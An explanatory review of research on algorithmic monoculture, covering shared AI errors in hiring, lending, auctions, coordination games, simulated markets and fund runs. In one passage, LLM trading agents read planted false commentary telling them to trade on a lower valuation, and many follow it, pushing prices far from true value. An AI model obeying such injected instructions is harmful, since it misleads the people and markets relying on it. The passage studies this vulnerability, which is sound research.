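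In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking does no harm. The model fills the list from the top, choosing each candidate at random from those left, with better candidates more likely to be chosen. Once one selector has taken the top candidate, the rest of the shared list is as good as a new one. The case against a shared algorithm therefore depends partly on whether, in practice, a list with the wrong person on top is also less reliable further down.

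### More than two firms

With three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found the same trap by computation, but the loss was tiny, with 0.551 per firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They also modeled five firms hiring in a known order from six candidates. The first firm always uses the algorithm if it is more accurate than a private ranking. The other four rank privately when the algorithm is only slightly more accurate, and all five use it when it is much more accurate. Between those extremes, every possible combination of choices by the last four firms is optimal at some level of accuracy, so firms needn't converge on one system even when the best one is available to all.

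*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the best achievable total welfare is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the original model is by Jon Kleinberg.) An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by departing alone, and the ratio between the two totals is called the price of anarchy. The bound holds for any number of firms and any number of private or shared rankings.

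The argument compares the total value of the firms' hires in equilibrium with the total under the best set of choices. In equilibrium, earlier firms will already have taken some of the people hired under the best choices. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half of it, because it includes them. Otherwise, people still available when their firm's turn comes account for more than half of the best total. If each firm switched to the ranking it uses under the best choices, while the others kept theirs, it would on average hire someone at least as good as the person it would have hired under those choices, whenever that person was still available. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the equilibrium total is again at least half of the best one.

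This result assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which rules out the changes of sign above. It also assumes that for any two candidates, the right order is at least as likely as the wrong one, whatever the rest of the list looks like. If rankings can violate this second assumption without limit, as a severely biased screening tool might, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer "rather reassuring", though a guarantee of half still allows a serious loss. In the worked example, the ratio is only 1.014.

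### When applicants choose too

In Peng and Garg (2023), *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, applicants also have preferences, and each can accept only one offer. Every firm estimates an applicant's true value v with some error. In a monoculture all firms share one estimate, v + X, while in a polyculture each firm f makes its own independent estimate, v + X_f. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In the basic model applicants' preferences over firms are random, and the matching reduces to one cutoff score shared by all firms. Applicants get an offer from every firm whose estimate of them clears the cutoff, and they accept the one they like best.

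An applicant finds a job in the monoculture if the one shared estimate clears the cutoff, and in the polyculture if the highest of many estimates does. A firm that makes an offer has usually overrated the applicant, but with enough firms every applicant is overrated by at least one, and the better applicants still have the higher top estimates. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the polyculture hires exactly the people with the highest true values, provided that very large errors are rare enough (normal errors qualify). In the monoculture, extra firms don't improve the selection.

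The comparison is easy to work out in one of their simulated markets, where values run evenly from 0 to 1, errors run evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. In the monoculture, the cutoff is then 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a job equals their value, so someone with a value of 0.9 is rejected one time in ten and someone with a value of 0.1 is hired one time in ten. The average value of those hired is 0.667. With very many firms judging independently, only the top half get jobs, and the average rises to 0.75. This gap is much larger than the one in the two-firm example, and with enough firms the polyculture hires better applicants on average even if each firm's judgement is far noisier than the shared algorithm.

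Applicants as a group do better in the monoculture because anyone who clears the shared cutoff clears it at every firm and so gets their first choice. In the polyculture the cutoff is higher, close to 1 in this market when there are many firms. An applicant worth 0.6 is then almost certain to find a job somewhere but has only a 10% chance at the firm they like best. In the monoculture the same applicant has a 60% chance of that job and a 40% chance of no job. Which is better depends on how much risk the applicant is willing to take.

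In this model, the same number of people go without a job with or without monoculture, because the number of jobs is fixed and an offer that one applicant turns down goes to another. Monoculture changes which people go without, and those it wrongly leaves out include some of the best applicants. But in Kim and colleagues' simulation, sharing a model left far more applicants without an interview, because one applicant could take up an interview slot at every firm.

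Peng and Garg also let applicants differ in how many applications they send. Extra applications don't help anyone in the monoculture, since every firm sees the same score. In the polyculture each application is another chance at a high score, so a weaker applicant who applies everywhere can displace a stronger one who applies to a few places. This displacement also reduces the firms' advantage from judging independently. It is a concern in American college admissions, where Peng and Garg cite figures showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

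Peng and Garg also simulated markets in which applicants agreed, to varying degrees, about which firms are best. Firms still made better hires under the polyculture in every setting tested, and the monoculture still gave applicants jobs they preferred.

The result about many firms requires their errors to be fully independent, and the errors of separately built AI systems are not. Suppose each firm's estimate of an applicant is v + Z + X_f, where v is the applicant's true value, Z is an error that all the firms share, and X_f is the firm's own independent error. As the number of firms grows, the independent errors stop mattering but the shared error remains, so the market hires the people with the highest v + Z rather than the highest v. Employers who moved from one AI vendor to many would therefore get only part of the improvement that Peng and Garg describe.

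Their model also takes monoculture or polyculture as given. It shows the harm from sharing a ranking in a large market, but not whether firms in that market would choose to share one, which Kleinberg and Raghavan determined for two firms.

### What else the model leaves out

Firms in the original model must pick one ranking and discard the other, whereas a real employer can buy a score and also hold an interview. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider a collective version of this idea. They agree that many different algorithms hold more information than one of equal quality, but point out that someone could combine them all into a single ensemble for everyone to use. Such a monoculture can do at least as well as the variety it replaces, and often better. Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure that it's practical, and rival employers may not want to contribute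 their own assessments of applicants to a common pool, as the ensemble would require.

The vendor in the model sells every client the same list, but it could sell each a different one. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same person. Retraining with new random choices can help if the errors come from random choices made during training. But if the dataset happens to contain nobody from some small group of qualified people, every model trained on it may reject members of that group.

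Real firms can also learn from what their rivals do. In the model, the second firm sees who has gone and moves down its list. Kleinberg and colleagues also let firms depart from their lists when their turn comes, and show that under minimal assumptions they have no need to. This changes when offers take time, because firms with the same list all pursue the same few people and some searches fail. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) assumes that firms share an algorithm and finds that total welfare can be drastically higher if they allow for this congestion when deciding whom to pursue than if they follow the ranking naively.

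Wages are fixed in the original model too. If every firm wants the same candidate, her pay should rise, and some firms would then hire someone cheaper from further down the list. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies this kind of response in a freight market where language models act for the shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings react to their choices. On the first day, the language models agreed on their choices about as strongly as theoretical models with fixed conditions would predict. Whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of language models.

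## When the rules of competition make shared errors better or worse

Whether shared errors raise or lower the risk of harm depends mainly on how many systems have to fail before harm occurs. As in the earlier example of two systems that each fail on 5% of cases, correlation lowers the risk when a single failure can cause harm, and raises it when every system has to fail.

Shared errors can reduce one harm and increase another in the same market. Suppose ten lenders each use an AI system that approves 5% of fraudsters and refuses 5% of creditworthy borrowers, and that everyone applies to all ten. A fraudster needs only one approval, so 40% of fraudsters get a loan if the systems' errors are independent, but only 5% do if the errors are identical. A creditworthy borrower goes without a loan only if all ten lenders refuse, which almost never happens with independent errors but happens 5% of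 the time with identical ones.

Even the protection against fraud is limited, because anyone who fools a shared system can borrow from all ten lenders. The expected number of fraudulent loans is 0.5 per fraudster whether or not the lenders share a system, so sharing reduces the damage only if most of it comes from the first loan. The chance of fooling the system also has to stay at 5%, and it may rise if fraudsters can learn from one lender's refusals how to get past the other nine.

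Some harms occur when several systems fail, even if the rest keep working. In these cases, independent failures are safer than shared ones if the network can absorb comfortably more failures than it usually has. If ten rival firms process payments, for example, the network might cope with two of them going down but not three. With a 5% failure rate, three or more go down together 1.2% of the time if failures are independent and 5% of the time if they are identical. If the network could cope with only one failure, identical firms would be safer, because two or more independent firms would be down 8.6% of the time. Identical firms are also safer if failures are common. At a 30% failure rate, three or more independent firms would be down 62% of the time, compared with 30% for identical ones.

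### The winner's curse

In some auctions, the item is worth the same to every bidder, as with an oil field or a portfolio of loans. The bidder who overestimates its value the most tends to win, and may pay more than it is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. One bidder's large mistake is enough to cause it, even if the other bidders are accurate.

Suppose N bidders estimate the value with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. We can split each bidder's error into a shared part and a private part:

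eᵢ = σ(√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Xᵢ),

where Z is the same for everyone, each Xᵢ belongs to one bidder, and all of them are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Since Z raises or lowers every estimate equally, the bidder with the largest Xᵢ has the highest estimate. The expected value of the largest error is therefore σ√(1 − ρ) times the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for N = 10. It falls from 1.54σ with independent errors to 0.97σ at ρ = 0.6.

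If ten bidders value a flat with a standard error of £20,000, the highest estimate is on average £30,800 too high when their errors are independent and £19,500 too high when they are correlated at ρ = 0.6. But the shared error makes the winner's overestimate less predictable, raising its standard deviation from £11,700 to £17,200. A sensible bidder can allow for the average overestimate by bidding below its own estimate, but not for the shared error. It learns nothing from winning about an error that every rival shares, and rival bids close to its own may even reassure it.

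AI bidders do fall for the curse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions in which copies of one language model bid against each other. Each copy received a noisy signal of an item's common value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. With GPT-4o as the bidder, the winners' average profits were:

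| Number of bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

In the first-price auctions, 24% of winners made a profit when there were four bidders, and none did when there were seven. This fits the theory, since the largest of seven errors is usually larger than the largest of four. Second-price auctions hurt winners less because the price depends on a less extreme estimate. (With ten independent normal errors, the second-largest averages 1.00σ.) Shah and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which human winners also lost more with seven bidders (about $3.68) than with four (about $1.68).

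In auctions where the item was worth the same uncertain amount to every bidder, all five models tested deviated more from the theoretical benchmark under first-price rules than under second-price rules. One of them, GPT-5-mini, made substantial errors in these auctions even though it bid almost exactly at the benchmark when each bidder knew its own value for the item.

The noise in the signals was independent, so these auctions don't test whether correlated estimates reduce the winner's curse. But the copies did share a strategic mistake, because they all allowed too little for the winner usually being too optimistic. Adding a few better bidders might not have helped much, since whoever makes the smallest allowance is still the most likely to win.

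### The unilateralist's curse

The most optimistic judgement can also prevail without an auction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who can each launch an initiative that would affect all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than is optimal, even when every agent cares only about the common good. This "unilateralist's curse" doesn't require competition, though rivalry could give agents another reason to go first.

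Suppose ten AI developers are each deciding whether to publish a tool that would do harm. Each publishes if its AI evaluator estimates that the tool's net value is positive. The true value is σ below zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. One developer acting alone would publish 16% of the time. With ten developers, at least one publishes 82% of the time if their evaluators' errors are independent, about 49% if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, and 16% if the errors are identical.

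The advantage reverses if the tool is beneficial. If its true value is σ above zero, ten independent evaluators will almost never all reject it, but ten identical ones will all reject it 16% of the time. Whether the developers should want similar evaluators therefore depends on whether releasing a harmful tool is worse than rejecting a beneficial one, and on how common each kind is.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. Agents can conform in this sense without making the same mistakes. If the ten developers averaged their independent estimates before deciding, they would publish the harmful tool 0.08% of the time. If their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.6, they would publish it 11% of the time, because averaging can't remove the shared error. Correlated evaluators reduce the danger when developers act alone but give less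 protection when they decide together.

### Rewards for matching and rewards for differing

Unlike the cases so far, many contests reward competitors for matching their rivals or for differing from them. For example, firms choosing a file format gain if they all choose the same one, while delivery companies lose if they all send their drivers to the same district.

For players who can act at random, differing is easier than matching. Suppose two players each choose one of n options. If they win only by matching, a player who picks at random wins 1/n of the time, whatever the other does. If they win only by differing, that player wins (n − 1)/n of the time. But two copies of a deterministic system given the same instructions always make the same choice, so they always win the matching game and always lose the differing game.

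Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how people and language models answer when they have to match a partner or differ from one. They put 12 open-ended questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", to 301 people and 16 models. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group also had to match an unseen partner, and a third had to differ from one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told the rules. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of rules, and the researchers calculated how often two randomly chosen answers agreed.

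| Rule | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the agreement under the first rule primary monoculture, because nobody had a reason to agree. They call the change under the other two rules strategic monoculture. The models adjusted to the rules. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when any positive number would do, and 79% of the time when they had to match. When copies of a model were told to differ, their agreement fell by 31 percentage points, more than it did for people. But they had agreed so often to begin with that they still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did.

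Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time even when told to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at differing. Most models wrote that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that follow the same reasoning can reach the same obscure answer.

The models could produce enough valid answers to agree less often. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount. Using two different models reduced it far more, as the last column of the table shows. Pairs that agreed more without incentives also agreed more when told to differ, so a test without incentives gives some indication of how a pair will behave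 in a contest.

Colours and cities have no wrong answers, so these agreement rates measure how often valid choices coincide, not how often errors do. Coinciding choices can still cause harm, as when two delivery companies send drivers to the same good district. Each answer was a single attempt, and the models had no chance to learn from earlier collisions.

### Identical learners can get stuck

One might expect repeated play to solve the problem, because rivals who keep colliding can learn to take different roles. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, prove that learners which start out identical can't do this in symmetric games that reward difference, if they learn by gradient steps. (A gradient step is a small change in the direction that most improves the learner's own payoff.)

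Hawk-Dove is a standard game of this kind. Two firms compete for a market worth 2. If one is aggressive (a hawk) and the other gives way (a dove), the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each, and two hawks lose 1 each. Let p and q be the probabilities that the firms play hawk. Against a rival who plays hawk with probability q, hawk earns 1 − 2q more than dove, so with a small step size η the firms adjust like this:

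p increases by η(1 − 2q), and q increases by η(1 − 2p).

If p and q start equal, each step changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal and move towards 1/2. At that point, both firms play hawk at the same time in a quarter of cases, and their combined payoff averages 1, compared with 2 if they never fought. If p and q start slightly apart, the gap between them grows by a factor of 1 + 2η at each step, until one firm always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. The point p = q = 1/2 is therefore a saddle point, which attracts identical learners and repels ones that differ.

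Karuturi and colleagues call the resulting loss of welfare the Price of Monoculture. They also derive a threshold, δ*, for how different the learners must be to escape it. In the small example above, any difference is enough if training lasts long enough, but a short run has much the same effect as a threshold because small differences have little time to grow. With η = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 grows to only about 0.36 in 100 steps.

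They tested the theory on simple learning programs and on language models playing repeated Hawk-Dove. They also tested it in Cournot competition, where several firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They report sharp changes in behaviour at the predicted thresholds, and welfare gaps under monoculture with p-values below 10⁻⁸ in every comparison. Such small p-values are strong evidence that the gaps exist, but they don't measure their size. The Cournot result must depend on which version of the game the firms play. In the textbook version, with linear demand and constant costs, the only equilibrium is symmetric, so identical firms lose nothing by being unable to take different roles. They would lose something if, for instance, each factory had a high fixed cost and the market needed only a few factories.

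The proof requires the learners to stay identical. Two firms that start with the same model but train it on their own dealings will soon have different models, because chance gives them different experiences. Even copies that stay identical can escape the trap if they remember past rounds. Once one happens to play hawk while the other plays dove, both can follow a rule of keeping those roles. The trap is therefore most likely to hold when a vendor updates one model for every customer and that model ignores past encounters.

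### When buyers pay for difference

Competition can also give firms a reason to become less alike. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) models producers who use AI tools to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. A producer can make a tool's outputs more or less varied by changing the prompt or the temperature, but can't change which outputs the tool ranks as more likely.

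In his simplest example, two producers use the same tool to make content of two types, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same type, they split its value. A producer with no rival would always make the first type, and if both did that they would earn 3 between them. Suppose instead that each makes the first type with probability p. Neither has a reason to change p when the two types bring in the same expected income:

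3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), which gives p = 4/5.

The producers now earn a combined 3.6 on average. They would earn 3.8 if both chose p = 3/5, but neither would stick to that, because a producer that moves towards the more valuable type gains partly at its rival's expense. If one switched to a tool that ranks the second type first, they could make one type each and earn a combined 5.

Raghavan proves that more producers, or a heavier penalty for duplication, always make the symmetric equilibrium more diverse, but never more diverse than the social optimum. He also proves that total welfare in any equilibrium is at least half the maximum. Competition therefore increases diversity, though often not enough. Employers who adopt a shared ranking in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model also end up with too little variety.

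He tested these predictions with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. In his main version, players who gave the same valid answer split the point. He sampled answers from six small language models at many temperatures and worked out which temperature each player would choose. As the theory predicts, the equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players.

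Llama 3.1 was the best model for a single player, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better because it still produced many different valid answers at higher temperatures, while much of Llama's extra variety consisted of wrong answers. Choosing a model by an ordinary benchmark, which scores each model alone, would therefore have led to the wrong choice for a game with many players.

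Rewording the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Raghavan ran each model with 33 combinations of prompt and temperature, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. A clustering program correctly grouped all the combinations by model, comparing only how the outputs were ranked. In a separate test, four image generators drew app icons. The images became more varied as the number of competitors grew, and the weaker generators still kept some of the market.

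These experiments show what self-interested players would choose given the models' outputs, not what companies have done. They also assume that producers are worse off when their outputs are similar. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems and have no reason to avoid one another's problems until somebody publishes the solutions. Similarly, a lender whose model wrongly refuses the same people as its rivals' models may have no incentive to change unless it notices the good customers it is missing.

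Competition may push AI developers to build similar models even when the companies that use them want distinctive ones. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) analyses developers who compete for a score that weights each category of skill the same way for all of them. They can end up investing in the same mix of skills even when their technologies are very different. Companies might then have only similar models to choose from.

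### Conditions for each result

| Situation | Effect of greater likeness | Holds if |
|---|---|---|
| One failure does all the harm | Lowers the risk | Likeness doesn't raise each system's failure rate |
| Harm needs every system to fail | Raises the risk | Likeness doesn't make each system much more accurate |
| Highest estimate wins an item of common value | Smaller but less predictable overpayment | Bidders don't adjust their bids for the curse |
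| Any one agent can launch an initiative | Fewer harmful launches, more good ones missed | Agents act separately |
| Players gain by matching | Helps the players | The shared choice doesn't harm anyone else |
| Players gain by differing | Hurts the players | They can't randomise well, communicate or take assigned roles |

In the last situation, competition will itself reduce likeness if firms bear the cost of duplication and can choose among systems that differ.

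The same competitors can face several of these situations at once. Suppose the ten bidders in the earlier example compete for ten flats, always bid their estimates and pay what they bid. Suppose also that the shared error is the same in every sale, perhaps because all their models missed a fall in demand. At ρ = 0.6, the expected average overpayment across the ten sales is £19,500, compared with £30,800 if the errors were independent. But the standard deviation of that average is £15,700 instead of £3,700. Winners therefore typically overpay by less when errors are correlated, but in a bad year they all overpay heavily at the same time.

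## How shared errors move a market

The bidders in the last example valued their flats without seeing one another's estimates. Traders in a market learn something about what others think from the price, because buying raises it and selling lowers it. If their AI systems share an error, that error moves the price, and the systems read the new price before they trade again. Whether the error then grows or fades depends on what other information the systems have and how easily the price moves.

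### From trade to price and back

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe this loop with two equations. The first gives the price after each round of trading:

P_t = P_{t−1} + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ is how far the price moves when the average trader buys one share. In a thin market δ is large, so a small imbalance between buyers and sellers moves the price a long way.

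The second equation splits each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − last price) + remainder.

The first part is corrective because it moves the price towards the true value. λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the trader's orders against the gap between value and price. The remainder is what the line doesn't explain, such as a response to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash.

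Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, δ is 1, and every trader buys half a share for each dollar of the gap. The average order is 10 shares, so the price rises to $110, then to $115 and $117.50 as the gap closes. Now suppose all the traders' systems misread a news story and buy 5 fewer shares each round. The price rises to $105, then to $107.50, and settles at $110, where the remaining $10 gap would prompt each trader to buy 5 shares but the misreading cancels the order. The price stays there as long as the misreading lasts. If 100 traders instead made independent mistakes of about that size, the price would typically end up only about $1 from $120. Adding traders doesn't shrink the shared error, for the same reason that averaging more models leaves a risk floor.

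Traders can also destabilise a market by responding in the same way to correct information. With δ = 5, the same traders would push the price from $100 to $150 in the first round and down to $75 in the second, and the swings would keep growing, even though every trader knows the share is worth $120. According to these equations, the swings grow whenever δ times the average λ is greater than 2. If only a fifth of the traders reacted to the gap between price and value and the rest traded at random, that product would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, and the price would settle near $120. Real traders would presumably trade less once they saw such swings, but until then their combined orders would keep pushing the price past $120.

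### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues first tested whether capable models share more of the remainder, the part of their orders that a linear function of the gap doesn't explain. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views, and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then subtracted the linear fit from each model's orders and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

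Pairs of models with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders. This held for two general measures of capability, MMLU-Pro exam scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of such models couldn't reduce the variance below 0.010. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging an unlimited number of these models would reduce the variance only slightly more than averaging two independent ones.

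The 21 pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. An appendix lists eight models (one more than the text), including Llama 3.2 3B, which has by far the lowest Arena rating. If that model was in the panel and its orders were erratic, its six pairs would combine low capability with low correlation, because a model that answers inconsistently can't correlate strongly with anything, as with the copies in Begin and colleagues' market. Those six pairs could then produce much of the trend by themselves.

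The finding about companies rests on even less evidence. The eight models include two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures. Sharing a company could still have a moderate effect, and Kim and colleagues found that it increased agreement in a sample of hundreds of models.

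It's also unclear how much of the remainder is error. Two models that both sell after an analyst's downgrade will have correlated remainders even if the downgrade was a good reason to sell, and better models may react more alike to analysts because they understand them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can include well-reasoned responses. It will also include any shared departure from a straight line, for example if every model ignores small gaps. The experiment therefore measures similar behaviour, some of which may not be a mistake.

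Some of the similarity between traders in the simulated market had little to do with AI. An appendix to the paper divides the remainder into a part common to models of one family, a part common to all traders, and individual noise. Mixing model families averages out the first part but not the second. In the simulation, the second part came mainly from giving every agent the same starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times, as any traders with identical portfolios might.

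### Sound signals and false commentary

The second experiment placed LLM agents in a market for a single share, together with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The market ran for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy signal of the true value.

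Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as LLM agents replaced noise traders, whether the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When every trader other than the market maker was an LLM agent, the error was lowest with Gemini, at 1.33, and highest with Sonnet, at 2.10. Gemini agents bought about 1.51 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and Sonnet agents bought about 1.15. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models, but its agents left the largest error because they traded most cautiously.

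The improvement in pricing is unsurprising, since agents with an estimate of the right value replaced traders who knew nothing. Comparing the agents with human traders or conventional trading programs would reveal more. Still, the experiment shows that traders can act alike without doing harm, because agents that agreed on roughly the right value brought the price to it faster.

In the third experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. The neutral comments were generic and pointed in different directions. The adversarial comments all falsely claimed that the displayed signal overstated the share's value by 25–30%, and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. With neutral comments, the LLM agents still priced the share better than noise traders did. With adversarial comments, tracking error grew as agents made up more of the market, reaching five to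 seven times that of a market with only noise traders.

The agents no longer reliably corrected the price. With neutral comments, every order they placed moved it towards the true value. With false comments, only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, so most of Sonnet's orders moved the price the wrong way. The most capable model again did worst, which fits the paper's title. But a model that is better at following instructions may simply have followed these more closely, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

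The size of the error depends heavily on what the commentary claimed. The true value averaged about $103 over the run, so a trader who fully believed the comments would price the share $26 to $31 too low. If the comments had claimed an overstatement of 5%, the same trader would have been off by about $5. The multiple of five to seven therefore applies to this particular attack and can't be used to estimate how badly LLM traders would do with ordinary bad news coverage.

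The simulated market contained only misled agents, random traders and a market maker that quoted prices around the current one, so nobody could exploit the mistake. In a real market, an investor who distrusted the commentary could buy the cheap shares, which would raise the price. Each simulated market also contained only one model family, with five random seeds per setting in the second experiment and three in the third. The experiments therefore don't show whether a mix of families would have resisted the commentary, or whether the correlations among the seven models in the panel would have made a market riskier.

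They show that the same agents can stabilise a price or distort it, depending on the information they share. This is better evidence for the concern about common inputs than for the claim that more capable models create more risk.

### Investors who withdraw together

Withdrawals can feed on themselves in the same way as trades. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper in the European Central Bank's series, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could take their money out early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay that, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, at the expense of those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each of the others receives

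2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if most others will stay, and leave if most others will leave.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning investors learn by trial and error, a method already common in algorithmic trading. They keep an estimate of what each action pays, and after each round they replace it with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. The LLM investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1. In each call, the model reasoned through a description of the fund and made one decision.

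When payoffs were certain, the Q-learning investors all withdrew if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. In a second version, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The expected payoffs were the same, so a rational investor who cares only about expected returns would have behaved as before. But the Q-learning investors now withdrew until θ reached about 0.85, even at values where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

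A run of defaults can teach investors to withdraw even when staying pays more on average. At θ = 0.8, an investor who stays earns an average of 1.6 if nobody withdraws. Five defaults in a row would lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of such a run is 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After switching to withdrawal, the investor rarely sees what staying would have paid, so it seldom corrects its estimate. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Because a default hits everyone who stayed at the same time, the investors learn the same wrong lesson, and each withdrawal makes staying less attractive to the rest.

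The LLM investors compared expected payoffs and behaved almost the same with and without default risk. They had trouble only in the middle range of θ, where the right choice depends on what others do. They split there even though they had the same prompt and a temperature of zero. Some expected the others to stay, while some assumed the worst and left. But when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they all followed the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the reading fell below a cutoff.

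Thirty copies of one model can disagree when a problem has two reasonable answers, and a change in the information they have can make them agree again. Disagreement makes a complete run less likely, but it also makes the number of withdrawals hard to predict, and Anand and colleagues treat that unpredictability as a risk in itself.

The comparison does not show whether LLM investors would stay invested in practice. The LLM investors played only once and never experienced a default, whereas the Q-learning investors had half a million rounds in which to suffer losses. An LLM that remembered its losses might also become too cautious. The tests used only one language model, and the Q-learning results depend on how much a default costs. When the fund repaid 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, the Q-learning investors no longer withdrew in the range where staying was always better.

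### Following the crowd and sharing a mistake

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two researchers in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether AI traders copy one another. They repeated, with AI traders, an experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the price adjusts after every trade to reflect the information in it. A trader who ignores the signal and does what most earlier traders did is herding.

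The four models tested, two versions of Claude plus Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, herded less than the professionals. They followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the humans. They traded the same way regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

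However, their reason for going against it was mistaken. In one session, two agents chose to buy at 15.52 even if they received a bad signal. One of them reasoned that a bad signal still leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so its expected value is 30. This ignores the earlier sales that had pushed the price down, each of which was evidence that the asset was worthless. An agent that took those sales into account would have valued the asset at about 7. Hansen and Lee found that the models calculated the value from the signal alone in nearly two thirds of decisions.

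Traders can therefore make the same mistake without copying each other. If enough of them reasoned this way, they would buy whenever the price fell below 30. That would work against a panic, but it would also hold up the price of a worthless asset. A low rate of herding doesn't imply a low error correlation. Hansen and Lee state that their work doesn't cover model monoculture.

The models could also be prompted to herd. In one version of the experiment, the price reacts slowly to trades, and following the crowd is sometimes the most profitable choice. The models never did this on their own, but when the researchers told them when it was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Firms that tune trading systems for profit may end up teaching them to herd.

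In another variation, Hansen and Lee changed the good signal from white to red and the bad signal from blue to green. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made every decision wrongly, selling on good signals and buying on bad ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much as before. A market made up only of the older model would have failed completely, but one that mixed the two would not have. All four models are now old, so the result is more useful as an example of how one misleading label can make every copy of a system fail than as a forecast.

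Simulated markets with other models also suggest that the choice of model matters. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a classic laboratory market with six traders and fifty periods, and found that behaviour varied widely across LLMs. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), LLM traders showed biases also seen in human investors, which together produced familiar market-wide patterns. If models from different makers do trade differently, using several of them gives a market some protection against shared errors, though Ross and colleagues' panel alone would give reason to doubt this.

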